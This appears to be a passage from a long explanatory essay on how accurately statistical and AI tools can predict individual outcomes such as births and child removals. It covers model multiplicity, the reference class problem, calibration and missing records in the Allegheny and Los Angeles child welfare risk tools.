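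More advanced algorithms didn't seem to help either. Ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method, won both parts. On the register data, a *transformer* (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained on sequences of life events scored 0.57, as did a language model adapted to life histories written out as text. Combining the best models brought no improvement. The top five register models all missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child.

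These results suggest that little learning error was left, meaning the teams predicted almost as well as anyone could with those features. They don't show how much of the remaining error was due to chance.

### How a simulation isolates chance

In a simulation, unlike in real data, researchers decide what is left to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, and intending to have a child within three years influence whether a person has a child. They copied these characteristics from real women in the survey to make the mix of people realistic.

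In the simulation, people who have a partner and intend to have a child try continuously from the start. Each month, the simulation draws at random whether they conceive, and then whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth, using probabilities from reproductive medicine. People without a partner have no children. People who have a partner but don't want a child have one only if their contraception fails, which is also random.

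Sivak and colleagues then fitted a regression to part of this population and tested it on the rest. The regression could use all three facts, so its errors could come only from the randomness built into the simulation. Its F1 score is therefore an upper limit for predictions in this population. A random forest, which can find more complicated patterns, gave the same result.

Suppose 100 couples start trying to have a child at the beginning of 2021, and each has a 5 percent chance per month of a conception that leads to a birth. Pregnancy takes about nine months, so they have roughly 27 months to conceive for the child to be born by the end of 2023. About 75 couples will succeed and 25 won't, and the only difference between them is luck. If the monthly chance were 20 percent, more than 99 would succeed. Over three years, luck in conceiving mostly averages out for couples who conceive easily,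 which is part of why the ceiling is fairly high.

The ceiling depends heavily on how many births result from contraceptive failure. An estimated 17 percent of Dutch births are unplanned, but in some of these cases people used no contraception or used it incorrectly, which a model could partly predict. If only 1 percent of births are due to random failure, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If all 17 percent are due to random failure, the ceiling falls to 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers.

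Some of what remains unpredicted below the ceiling is also chance rather than ignorance, because the simulation includes only a few kinds of chance. Simulated people never change their minds, and no couple splits up or delays having a child because someone lost a job. Sivak and colleagues consider their ceiling conservative for such reasons, so the true limit is probably lower.

The gap between the best models and the ceiling hasn't been shown to be irreducible either. Some of it was clearly due to missing information, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data. A register model would presumably also do better if it included data on people's intentions. The gap is a mixture of missing facts, imperfect models and chance that nobody has simulated, in proportions we can't determine from the challenge.

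To reach the ceiling, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66 percent to somewhere between 83 and 99 percent without losing precision. The teams raised recall by 8 percentage points over all rounds of the survey competition.

### How accurate are the tools that agencies use?

Neither study predicted the outcomes that child welfare agencies want to predict. The agencies' models usually predict two years ahead rather than three or six, and they are trained on more cases than most surveys have. These differences could make them more accurate. But Cantrell and colleagues note that administrative records may contain weaker features than a survey designed by social scientists, and the births challenge is an example.

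Published figures exist for two large US tools, Allegheny's and a model that Los Angeles County has used since August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the second. The model alerts supervisors to the 10 percent of new investigations with the highest estimated risk, so that they can give these more attention. It isn't used to help decide whether to investigate. The developers used LASSO with 292 features and 341,428 records from 2016 and 2017, all from the child welfare system. Like Allegheny's tool, the model predicts foster care within two years.

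| | Allegheny, version 2 | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 76% | 83% |
| Share flagged as high-risk | 24% of referrals | 10% of investigations |
| Foster care within two years, if flagged | 43 to 48% | 57% |
| Foster care within two years, if not flagged | about 12 to 13% | 8% |
| Share of all placements that the flag caught | about 54% | 41% |

(The Allegheny figure for unflagged referrals is not in the methodology report but follows from the others.)

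The Los Angeles flag is more often right, partly because it goes to fewer cases, but it also misses more of the placements. The two counties investigate different mixes of families, so the figures don't prove that one model is better.

R-squared puts these tools on roughly the same scale as the research studies. If every flagged child in Los Angeles gets a prediction of 57 percent and every other child gets 8 percent, R-squared is a little under 0.2. The same calculation for Allegheny gives 0.12 to 0.13. The full scores contain more information than a flag, so the models' real values are probably somewhat higher. Still, on this rough comparison, the child welfare tools are not dramatically more accurate than the best prediction of grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, despite having a shorter horizon and much larger files.

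An agency may not need anything better if all it wants is a ranking. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out how many of the people in greatest need a ranking finds. They assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve. Let β be the share of the population that counts as worst-off and α the share that the agency has the capacity to check. The fraction of the worst-off whom the agency finds is then

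$$V=\frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\;\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\;\sqrt{R^2}\big)}{\beta}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cutoff on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person falls below both the prediction cutoff and the outcome cutoff when the correlation between predictions and outcomes is the square root of R-squared.

If an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can check only a fifth of the population, picking people at random finds 20 percent of them. Using a model with an R-squared of 0.03, the median of the 484 outcomes, the agency finds 27 percent. With an R-squared of 0.2, about what most current systems achieve according to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, it finds 41 percent, and with 0.53 it finds 59 percent. So even a model with an R-squared of 0.2, which predicts individuals poorly, can double the number of people in need whom the agency reaches, though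 the agency still misses more than half of them.

This measure of value ignores false positives. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues have in mind programs such as help for job seekers, where they see no harm in checking somebody who turns out not to need it. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job training, but not for an investigation of a family. The assumption fits the Los Angeles alert better than the Allegheny hotline because in Los Angeles the investigation has already begun.

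Accuracy also depends on which outcome one checks. In the California comparison of a predictive model with a checklist, 74.9 percent of the children whom the model ranked highest entered foster care. But according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, only 33.0 percent of the same group had a substantiated allegation of abuse, and 29.5 percent had three or more further referrals. The model still predicted better than the checklist on every measure. In the checklist's group, the rates for those last two outcomes were 12.8 and 12.7 percent.

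The rarest harms are the hardest to predict. In Allegheny, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with more later deaths and near-deaths serious enough for a state-mandated review, but each extra point on the 20-point scale went with only about 0.07 more such cases per 1,000 children. If the increase is even across the scale, the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 20 is about 1.4 cases per 1,000. Even among children with high scores, almost none will die or nearly die.

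Of the referrals that version 2's original rule flagged as low-risk, 7.6 percent still led to a placement within two years. The rule covered only referrals where every child was over 12.

All these figures should be treated with some caution, partly because the developers tested their models on cases from the same years as the training data. Cantrell and colleagues, who did the same, warn that this makes accuracy look better than it will be in use, because patterns change over time. Records change too, and Allegheny had to drop public benefit records and most behavioral health features from version 2 because the data no longer matched what the county had collected earlier. When the Los Angeles model went into use, the patterns it relied on were already at least three and a half years old.

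The other problem is the lack of a simple benchmark. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared four methods that all started from the same 451 features, which doesn't tell us how well a supervisor could do by, say, counting past referrals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which a single variable, or information about the neighborhood or school district alone, was competitive with complex models. A county about to buy a model should ask how it compares with a simple count, which would be cheaper and easier to explain to a family.

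### Do newer AI methods change the picture?

Entries to the births challenge closed in October 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues deliberately used standard, widely available methods, so neither study tests the strongest AI models of late 2026. A stronger model might reduce learning error, especially where there are few cases. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how jobs, marriages and illnesses tend to follow one another, so it doesn't have to learn all this from the study's data.

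In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey as text and trained an existing language model of moderate size to continue them. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model predicted the next event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for XGBoost and 52.9 percent for logistic regression. Its advantage was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event. The model got both right in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for XGBoost.

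This is an improvement, but the task is easier than an agency's. The model predicted which event comes next, whereas a hotline screener wants to know whether a particular event will happen at all. Some events also follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict when a specified event would happen, it was off by 4.2 years on average, more than twice the length of the window that child welfare models use.

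The results also differ from those of the births challenge, where a language model trained on life histories failed to beat decision trees. One possible reason is that the Dutch teams had millions of cases, so a language model's background knowledge could add less. The approach is spreading to other registers. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that text histories worked well for predicting who would move.

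General-purpose models have been less successful at predicting individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, gave models some of a person's questionnaire answers or writings and asked them to predict withheld answers or traits. Across 29 areas of behavior, leading language models had an average accuracy of 0.39 to 0.42, while a model trained for the task reached 0.50. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models, most of them small, were worse than ordinary regression at estimating how satisfied people in 64 countries were with their lives. Both studies tested predictions of what people were like at the time, which should be easier than predicting what will happen to them years later.

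*Tabular foundation models* may be more immediately useful to agencies because they work with ordinary tables of records. Developers train them in advance, mostly on huge numbers of artificial tables, so that they can predict the unknown outcomes in a new table without further training. The best known is TabPFN, and its developers say that it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. The statisticians' review *TabPFN* (2025) found that it sometimes beat LASSO even where LASSO's assumptions were correct.

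Most agencies' datasets used to be too large for these models. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first TabPFN was built for at most 1,000 rows and 100 features. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, takes 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, enough for the 32,224 records and 451 features from which the Allegheny developers trained version 2 of their model. TabPFN-3 takes up to a million rows. Cantrell and colleagues call it an open question how well such models would predict their 484 outcomes. An agency could test one on its own old cases with fairly little work, comparing its predictions with those from the agency's current model and from a single feature.

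None of these newer studies predicts foster care from agency records. LASSO, random forests and XGBoost agreed so closely in Allegheny that a better method for the same table might improve predictions very little. Language models could make a bigger difference by drawing new features from *casenotes*, the free-text records that caseworkers keep about a family. These features might include the kind of facts that the survey missed, such as the help Lola got from her neighbor.

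## Whether one person has a single true risk

If the survey had asked who got Lola ready for school, the model might have predicted better grades for her, even though her life would have been the same. A family's risk score also depends on what was recorded, so a score of 20 percent may not describe the family at all.

### One family in several groups

Suppose a county has 10,000 past families whose records match on every feature, and 20 percent of them had a child removed within two years. The county then looks up two more facts, whether a grandparent lives nearby and whether a parent has a steady job. Each of the four combinations contains 2,500 families, with these removal rates:

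| | Steady job | No steady job | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent nearby | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| No grandparent nearby | 16% | 44% | 30% |
| All | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A newly reported family has a grandparent nearby but no parent with a steady job. Its risk is 20 percent if the county compares it with all 10,000 families, 10 percent if compared with families with a grandparent nearby, 30 percent if compared with families without a steady job, and 16 percent if the county uses both facts. All four numbers correctly describe past families. A *reference class* is the group of similar people whose event rate is used as one person's risk. The *reference class problem* is that everyone belongs to many such groups, and the groups have different rates.

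Even the narrowest group, which seems the natural choice and gives a risk of 16 percent, could be narrowed further. The county could also ask whether the mother grew up in foster care, or how often the family has moved. Each answer would change the rate and shrink the group, until only the new family was left, and nobody knows its outcome yet. The county has to stop before then, and wherever it stops, one more fact might have raised or lowered the family's risk.

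Sometimes there is no narrowest group. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's risk of failing from his results in other exams, or from other students' results in statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything we know. A screener has the same difficulty with a family that neighbors have reported five times without any investigator finding abuse. The family's own history suggests a low risk, while the record of other families with five reports may suggest a high one.

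### What the 20 percent could be

The simplest answer is that a risk is a group's event rate. An agency can check this rate by counting, and it is often useful, but people easily mistake it for an individual's own risk. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the number to a testing company's website, which gave it as the upper end of the risk for anyone with a mutation in either of two genes.

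Another answer is that a probability is a degree of belief. On this view, 20 percent describes the odds at which a forecaster would bet on the family losing a child, given what the forecaster knows. This makes sense even for an event that can happen only once. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out precisely how such beliefs relate to group rates. If you have no reason to distinguish between the members of a large group, and you learn the group's event rate, that rate should become your probability for each of them. But if you then learn that Karl is unusually bright, you have a reason to distinguish him from the others, and the group's rate is no longer your probability for him.

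*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the reference class problem, because the forecaster still has to decide which facts about a family should count, and how much. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main accounts of probability have their own version of the problem, unless they are too uninformative to guide decisions. On Hájek's view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the family's risk" is incomplete until the forecaster specifies which facts it is based on, and the view does not settle which facts to use.

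The third answer is closest to how people talk. It says that risk is a property of the individual, a *propensity*, just as arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever eats it. The family would then have a true risk whether or not anyone had estimated it, but nobody can measure that risk because the family lives through the next two years only once.

Even repeating the event might not establish a single true risk. Suppose Karl can retake the exam as often as he likes, but each failure shakes his confidence and each pass restores it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one ball for "pass" and one for "fail". Each attempt is a random draw, after which the ball goes back in along with another of the same kind. Karl's chance of failing the first attempt is one half. However, his failure rate over thousands of attempts could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, with every value equally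 likely, depending on the early draws. The long-run rate is therefore a poor definition of his risk on the first attempt. Dawid sees a parallel in criminal careers, where one offense may make the next more likely.

Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the value at which the rate among matching families would settle as an agency added more and more facts. Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle, and little evidence that it does, since that group shrinks to nothing as facts are added. If the world is deterministic, every family's deep risk is either 0 or 100 percent, and 20 percent is no family's true risk.

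Dawid suggests that a forecaster assessing whether a prisoner named Cain will commit a violent act if released on parole should state a probability based on everything known about Cain and people like him. Others can't check that one number, but they can check whether the forecaster's many past probabilities matched what happened. They shouldn't judge the forecaster by how close the number is to Cain's objective risk, because, as Dawid says of such risks, "there are no such things!" Dawid also thinks a law could specify which facts a risk assessment may use. That would make the numbers less informative about each person but easier to test.

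This seems right to me as a rule for reading scores, if not as metaphysics.

A county that reports a 20 percent risk for a family should be able to say that about 20 in 100 past families with similar records had a child removed.

### Why calibration doesn't pick out one number

Calibration can't show which number is right, because calibrated models can give the same family different scores. In a calibrated model, the outcome occurs in 20 of every 100 families scored at 20 percent. A model that gives all 10,000 families a score of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated. So is one that uses only the grandparent and assigns 10 or 30 percent, one that uses only the job and assigns the same two scores, and one that uses both. These four models give the new family 20, 10, 30 and 16 percent, respectively.

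Dawid gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50 percent chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who always announces 0 or 100 percent and is always right.

Checking calibration separately for each racial group doesn't solve this either. Defenders of this check often say that a given score then means the same probability for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that belonging to a group is not, by itself, a reason to think the group's rate is relevant to a particular member.

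Accuracy narrows the choice of model. The average squared error is 0.160 for the model that gives everyone 20 percent and 0.138 for the model that uses both facts, so the county should prefer the second model if it has both facts. But the grandparent model and the job model tie at 0.150, and they give different scores to half of the families. This is *model multiplicity*, in which several models are equally accurate overall but score the same person differently.

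Multiplicity is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the outcome. Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to put a margin of error around one person's risk. They imagined a card game that a player wins 75 percent of the time, and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. Dawid calls this a misuse of the formula. On a single deal the player either wins or loses, and the 75 percent is known exactly. A family's outcome is also uncertain, but so is its estimated risk, because another reasonable model might have produced a different number. Researchers can measure the uncertainty in the estimate by building those other models.

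### Scoring the same 100 patients 59,400 times

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, used a very large number of different models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor was malignant for the same 100 patients at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium.

They started from a logistic regression with six features, including the patient's age, tumor size and a blood marker. They then combined 33 modeling choices, such as using a random forest instead of regression, with six ways of measuring the features and handling missing values, and with three sources of training data, hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. This gave 594 versions. They trained each version on 100 random samples of 400 patients, producing 59,400 models, and repeated this with samples of 2,000 and 10,000.

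| Training cases | 95% range, only the sample varied | 95% range, everything varied | Against the majority decision, only the sample varied | Against the majority decision, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The 95 percent range is the width of the middle 95 percent of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. The last two columns show how many models, for an average patient, differed from most of the models on whether the risk was above the 10 percent threshold for recommending surgery.

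With 10,000 training cases, drawing a different sample hardly changed patients' estimated risks. Varying everything still moved the average patient's estimate over a range of 0.39, equal to the difference between a 10 percent risk and a 49 percent risk. One patient's estimates covered almost the entire scale. Average accuracy did not reveal this variation, since the AUC was about 93 percent in both cases.

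This medical evidence may not apply to public services. The tumors were malignant in 37 percent of cases, and estimates have less room to vary when an event is rare. The larger training samples consisted of synthetic patients modeled on real ones. With 10,000 training cases, the models' AUCs ranged from 83 to 98 percent, and some models would not have helped in deciding whom to operate on. Part of the 0.39 therefore reflects disagreement between good models and bad ones, which is less troubling than disagreement between equally good ones.

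Other aspects of the study probably made the range too small. All the models used the same six features, whereas the Allegheny developers had hundreds to choose from. Barreñada and colleagues also suggest that estimates may be less stable where models are less accurate, as they are in child welfare.

### The same test on public-sector data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, ran a similar test on criminal justice data. They used a well-known dataset of people scored by COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether someone will reoffend. They trained 101 random forests, each on a different random resample of the same training data, and looked at how often the forests agreed about each person. Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction:

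$$SC = 1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Here B is the number of models, B₁ the number that predict reoffending and B₀ the number that don't. Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models give the same prediction, and just under 0.5 if they split 50 to 51. About half of the people scored below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models gave the opposite prediction from the rest. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model one happened to pick.

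Random forests trained on a small dataset vary a lot from sample to sample, so an agency with more records could expect less variation. Results also differed between datasets. When Cooper and colleagues predicted incomes from census data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

A newer study of a tool in actual use is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. In 39 percent of cases, the person returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo searched for models that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models agreed with one another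 substantially more than the theoretical minimum that Singh and Castillo calculated for such a set.

But all of these models were simple point systems with whole-number weights, and a warning sign could never lower a person's score. They also used the same records to predict the same outcome. Because the models were so similar, their predictions could differ in fewer ways than those in the ovarian cancer study.

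The two studies suggest that the amount of disagreement between models depends heavily on the data and on how much the models may vary, so an agency has to measure the disagreement in its own case. In Allegheny, three methods had almost the same AUC, but we can't tell from that how often they would flag the same children. The county could find out by scoring its old referrals with all three.

Even if every model agreed on a person's score, the score could still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity is about whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. In the Dutch births challenge, for instance, the best models using register data missed many of the same people.

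### Does multiplicity make decisions arbitrary?

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes what an earlier paper called a "crisis of justifiability". If one model would refuse a person a loan and an equally accurate model would approve it, the person may have grounds to question the decision. Applied to a child welfare hotline, the argument runs roughly like this:

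1. Two models are equally accurate, but only one of them flags this family.
2. Nothing in the evidence favors the model that the county uses.
3. Whether the county investigates the family therefore depends on something unrelated to the family, such as which random sample the developers drew.
4. A decision that depends on such a thing is arbitrary.
5. A public agency should not make arbitrary decisions about something as serious as an investigation.

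It follows that the county shouldn't investigate the family because of the flag.

The first premise is true of some families under almost any tool, but the number could be small. If two models put a family's risk at 16 and 17 percent, the difference affects whether the family is flagged only when the threshold lies between those figures. The third premise is only partly true where officials make the decision and often override the flag, as they do in Allegheny, although a flag can still affect the outcome in close cases.

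The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Any threshold treats some nearly identical people differently, as the pass mark in an exam does. Without a tool, the decision may depend on which screener picks up the phone. There is good reason to worry about a model's quirks, because a county with a single model will repeat them at every call, while a family unlucky with one screener may get another the next time. But that is hardly a reason to think that screeners are less arbitrary.

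Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model is worth using if it improves outcomes for the population, even when an equally useful model would recommend the opposite treatment for a particular patient. This is a strong argument for having some tool rather than none, but a less convincing answer to a family that wants to know why the county selected them. They also want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients and decide together with them. A patient can refuse surgery, but parents who are visited by an investigator usually had no part in the decision.

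### Averaging the models or reconciling them

Agencies can also reduce the disagreement itself, most easily by training many models and using their average or majority vote, which is more stable than any one model's prediction. This does little for a person on whom the models split 50 to 51, so Cooper and colleagues make no prediction when self-consistency is too low. In the census data, the predictions they withheld would have been wrong close to 40 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those they made. But with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the same method would leave almost half of the people in the COMPAS data without a prediction.

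Singh and Castillo point out that averages are harder to explain. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. This gives the benefit of the doubt to a prisoner asking for parole. It works less well in child welfare, where the lowest score may spare the parents an investigation but leave a child in danger.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue against the second premise. They prove that if two models disagree substantially about many people, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of the models.

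For example, the grandparent model predicts 10 percent for the 2,500 families with a grandparent nearby and no steady job, while the job model predicts 30 percent. They can't both be right about the group's average, and the group is large enough for the county to check. The actual rate was 16 percent, so the county corrects both predictions to 16. It does the same for the 2,500 families with a steady job and no grandparent nearby. The models' predictions now match for every family, and the average squared error of each model has fallen from 0.150 to 0.144.

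The general procedure repeats such corrections until the two models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people. Each correction lowers the squared error of the corrected model by at least αε²/16. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the number of corrections T has a limit, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' initial errors:

$$T \le (B_1+B_2)\cdot\frac{16}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

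Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues tried the procedure on five datasets, including COMPAS, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). The procedure finished quickly and left the models with almost identical predictions.

On this account, equally accurate models continue to give different predictions mainly because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, such as a linear formula. A county that finds two equally accurate models that seriously disagree has evidence that a better one can be built, and so a reason not to settle for either.

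Two models can agree and both be wrong, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, both corrected models still predict a 10 percent risk for families with a grandparent and a job, whose actual rate is 4 percent, and a 30 percent risk for families with neither, whose actual rate is 44 percent. The models' predictions for these families never differed, so the procedure did not change them. A calibration check would catch this error, but it would not reveal a fact that neither model includes.

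The models will also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gets little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99 percent of everyone else. They reply that because people like Kasey are so few, an agency can send their cases to a panel of experts or give each person the most favorable prediction.

A more serious limit is that the procedure requires both sides to accept the same data. It can't settle whether a county should predict removals or repeat reports, or whether it should use data from its own families or a neighboring county's. The ovarian cancer study varied measurement and hospitals together with modeling choices, so its overall range doesn't show how much of the disagreement reconciliation could remove. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly concludes that making predictions about many people at once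 eases the reference class problem, but that statistics alone can't solve it for one individual.

An agency can at least find out whose scores depend heavily on the choice of model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes that companies supplying predictive tools under the European Union's AI Act tell the agencies using them how often equally accurate models conflict about each person. An official could then see whether a family's flag would remain under almost any reasonable change to the model or disappear under half of them.

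## How missing and contradictory records add uncertainty

The examples so far assumed that an agency has the same facts about every family and that those facts are correct. Real files have gaps and entries that contradict each other.

### What a missing fact does to a score

In the earlier example, 5,000 of the county's past families had no grandparent nearby. Of these, 16 percent of those with a steady job had a child removed, compared with 44 percent of those without one. Now the county receives a call about a family with no grandparent nearby, and it doesn't know whether the parents have a steady job. Half of the 5,000 families had one, so the county's best estimate is the average of the two rates, 30 percent.

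For such families, the missing fact raises the average squared error from 0.190 to 0.210. The increase is the square of the 14-percentage-point difference between each possible risk and the average, so a missing fact that hardly affects the risk would add almost no error.

The score doesn't show whether a record is missing. A family with a gap in its file and a family with a complete file can both score 30 percent, and about 30 in 100 families of either kind would have a child removed. But for the family with the gap, one phone call would change the estimate to 16 or 44 percent.

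The 30 percent is also right only if the gap is unrelated to the job. Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* if the gaps are purely accidental, as when a software fault deletes every tenth entry. Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on facts the agency has. For example, families new to the county may have more gaps, but the county can allow for this by comparing them with other new arrivals. If the chance of a gap depends on the missing fact itself, the data are *missing not at random*, and the gap is a clue to the family's risk.

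Suppose parents without a steady job leave the question about work blank half the time, while parents with one leave it blank a tenth of the time. Of the 5,000 families, 1,500 then have a blank, and 1,250 of those have no steady job. The removal rate is 39 percent for the 1,500 families with a blank and 26 percent for the 3,500 who answered. A county that studied only the completed answers would underestimate the risk for families with a blank by 13 percentage points. It could find the mistake by checking how often past families with a blank later had a child removed.

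An assessment can be missing because a family is in serious difficulty or because a caseworker saw little need for help. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) examines 277 families at an agency in the US Midwest that had to complete standard risk assessments at the beginning and end of each case. The researchers could use scores from a questionnaire for parents in only 145 cases, and scores from both the questionnaire and the caseworkers' own ratings in only 133. Some parents had refused to take part, and others were in the hospital, in jail or missing. In other cases, the caseworker had skipped the assessment because the family's needs were low.

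### When no record counts as "no"

An unanswered survey question leaves a blank, but information missing from administrative records often leaves no visible gap. For example, a county jail's database has no entry for someone who was jailed only in another county, just as it has none for someone who has never been to jail.

In version 2 of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues set a feature to zero whenever the data needed to calculate it were missing. One feature counts the months a parent spent in the Allegheny County Jail in the past year, so a parent who spent that year in a jail elsewhere would get a zero. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the county's data cover publicly funded mental health, drug and alcohol services, so they also leave out treatment that people pay for themselves.

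Consider two families with the same history. Both mothers were treated for depression, and both families ran short of money after a job loss. One mother went to a public clinic and the family received food stamps, which left two items in the county's data. The other mother saw a private therapist and the family lived on savings, which left none. If n is the number of recorded items, a simple logistic model might estimate the risk like this:

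$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-3+0.8n)}}$$

The first family scores 20 percent and the second scores 5 percent, even though the same things happened to both.

The 5 percent estimate could easily pass a calibration check. Suppose 1,000 families have no recorded items. Of these, 900 have no such history and a risk of 3 percent, while 100 have the same history as our two families and a risk of 20 percent. About 27 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 will have a child removed. That is 4.7 percent of the 1,000, close to the model's estimate of 5 percent, even though the estimate is only a quarter of the actual risk for the 100 families with a history.

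Some of the difference between the two families' scores might be justified, because savings and private insurance may protect a family, so the same illness may not carry the same risk. Public records also don't always raise a score. The county reports that under version 1, receiving public benefits was associated with a *lower* score for 45 percent of families. A tool has more information about people who use public services, but we can't assume that it always overestimates their risk.

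One remedy is to drop the features that cover only some families. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby Methodology* (2020) describes a model that helps decide which families with newborns to offer extra support. The developers left out features that may be available for only some newborns, such as services paid for by Medicaid. This treats families more equally but makes the predictions less accurate. Suppose the county in our example has another 100 families with two recorded items and a risk of 20 percent. If the county ignores the items, all 1,100 families get a score of about 6 percent, and it can no longer pick out any of the 200 whose risk is 20 percent.

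Some records are missing because the law requires agencies to erase them. In Pennsylvania, agencies must erase unfounded reports of maltreatment after about 16 months to protect people from old accusations that nobody substantiated, even though this loses some information. Founded reports stay for about five years and four months, or until the child turns 23. The Allegheny tool can't use a report once it is erased, so a family whose unfounded report is 15 months old may get a different score from a family whose report is 17 months old.

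Other gaps come from linking records. If a person has two ID numbers in the county's system, the score may leave out everything stored under the second one. The county uses a matching program to find these duplicates but acknowledges that the program misses some. Looser matching would catch more of them, but it would also merge the records of some different people who have similar names and birth dates.

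Under version 1, the county investigated 23 percent of referrals for families it knew too little about to score, compared with 31 percent of referrals with low scores. The calls about unscored families may have been less serious. Screeners may also have found the lack of a history reassuring, which would be reasonable for some of these families but not for those whose history was recorded elsewhere.

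### Filling gaps, flagging them or warning about them

One way for an agency to handle a known gap is *imputation*, which means filling in a plausible value based on other families. Another is to treat "unknown" as a separate answer with its own weight in the model. The table compares these methods with counting a blank as "yes" or "no", for the 5,000 families with no grandparent nearby. The imputation row is for a county that trained its model only on the families who answered, then gave each blank the average of their answers. The other rows are for a county that trained its model on all 5,000 families and treated past blanks the same way as new ones.

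| How the county treats a blank | Score if the job is unknown | Score if a steady job is on record | Score if no steady job is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| As "no steady job" | 41% | 16% | 41% |
| As "steady job" | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Imputation from families who answered | 26% | 16% | 44% |
| As a separate answer, "unknown" | 39% | 16% | 44% |
| *Actual removal rate* | *39%* | *16%* | *44%* |

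If the county sets missing values to zero, the wording of the feature determines which of the first two rows applies. If 1 means "has a steady job", the model treats families with a missing value as having no steady job. If 1 means "out of work", it treats them as employed. This also hurts the families who truthfully reported a steady job, because the model gives them 25 percent instead of 16.

Imputation done this way doesn't harm the families who answered, but it assumes that the others resemble them. The resulting score also looks like any other, so an official can't tell that a value was guessed. *Multiple imputation* shows the uncertainty by filling each gap several times with different plausible values. Some copies of the family's file would score 16 percent and others 44, and an official who saw both numbers would know that the job matters. But too many of the copies would show a steady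 job, because the imputed values are still based on the families who answered.

Treating "unknown" as a separate answer gives the best scores here because it uses the missing answer as evidence, but it doesn't show why the answer is missing. At the agency that Moon and colleagues studied, one "unknown" would have covered both the jailed parents and the families whose needs were low. Missing answers can also stop being informative. If the county redesigned its form so that only software faults produced blanks, the actual rate for families with a blank would fall to 30 percent, but the model would still predict 39 percent. A parent with a steady job who prefers not to discuss it would also get a score of 39 percent instead of 16.

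The Allegheny developers combined zeros with flags for missing data in many categories of features. Version 2 still included flags for a father's unknown education, a missing poverty rate and missing information about whether the mother smoked before pregnancy. The flag for the father's education may partly indicate that the birth certificate names no father, rather than that a named father's education is unknown.

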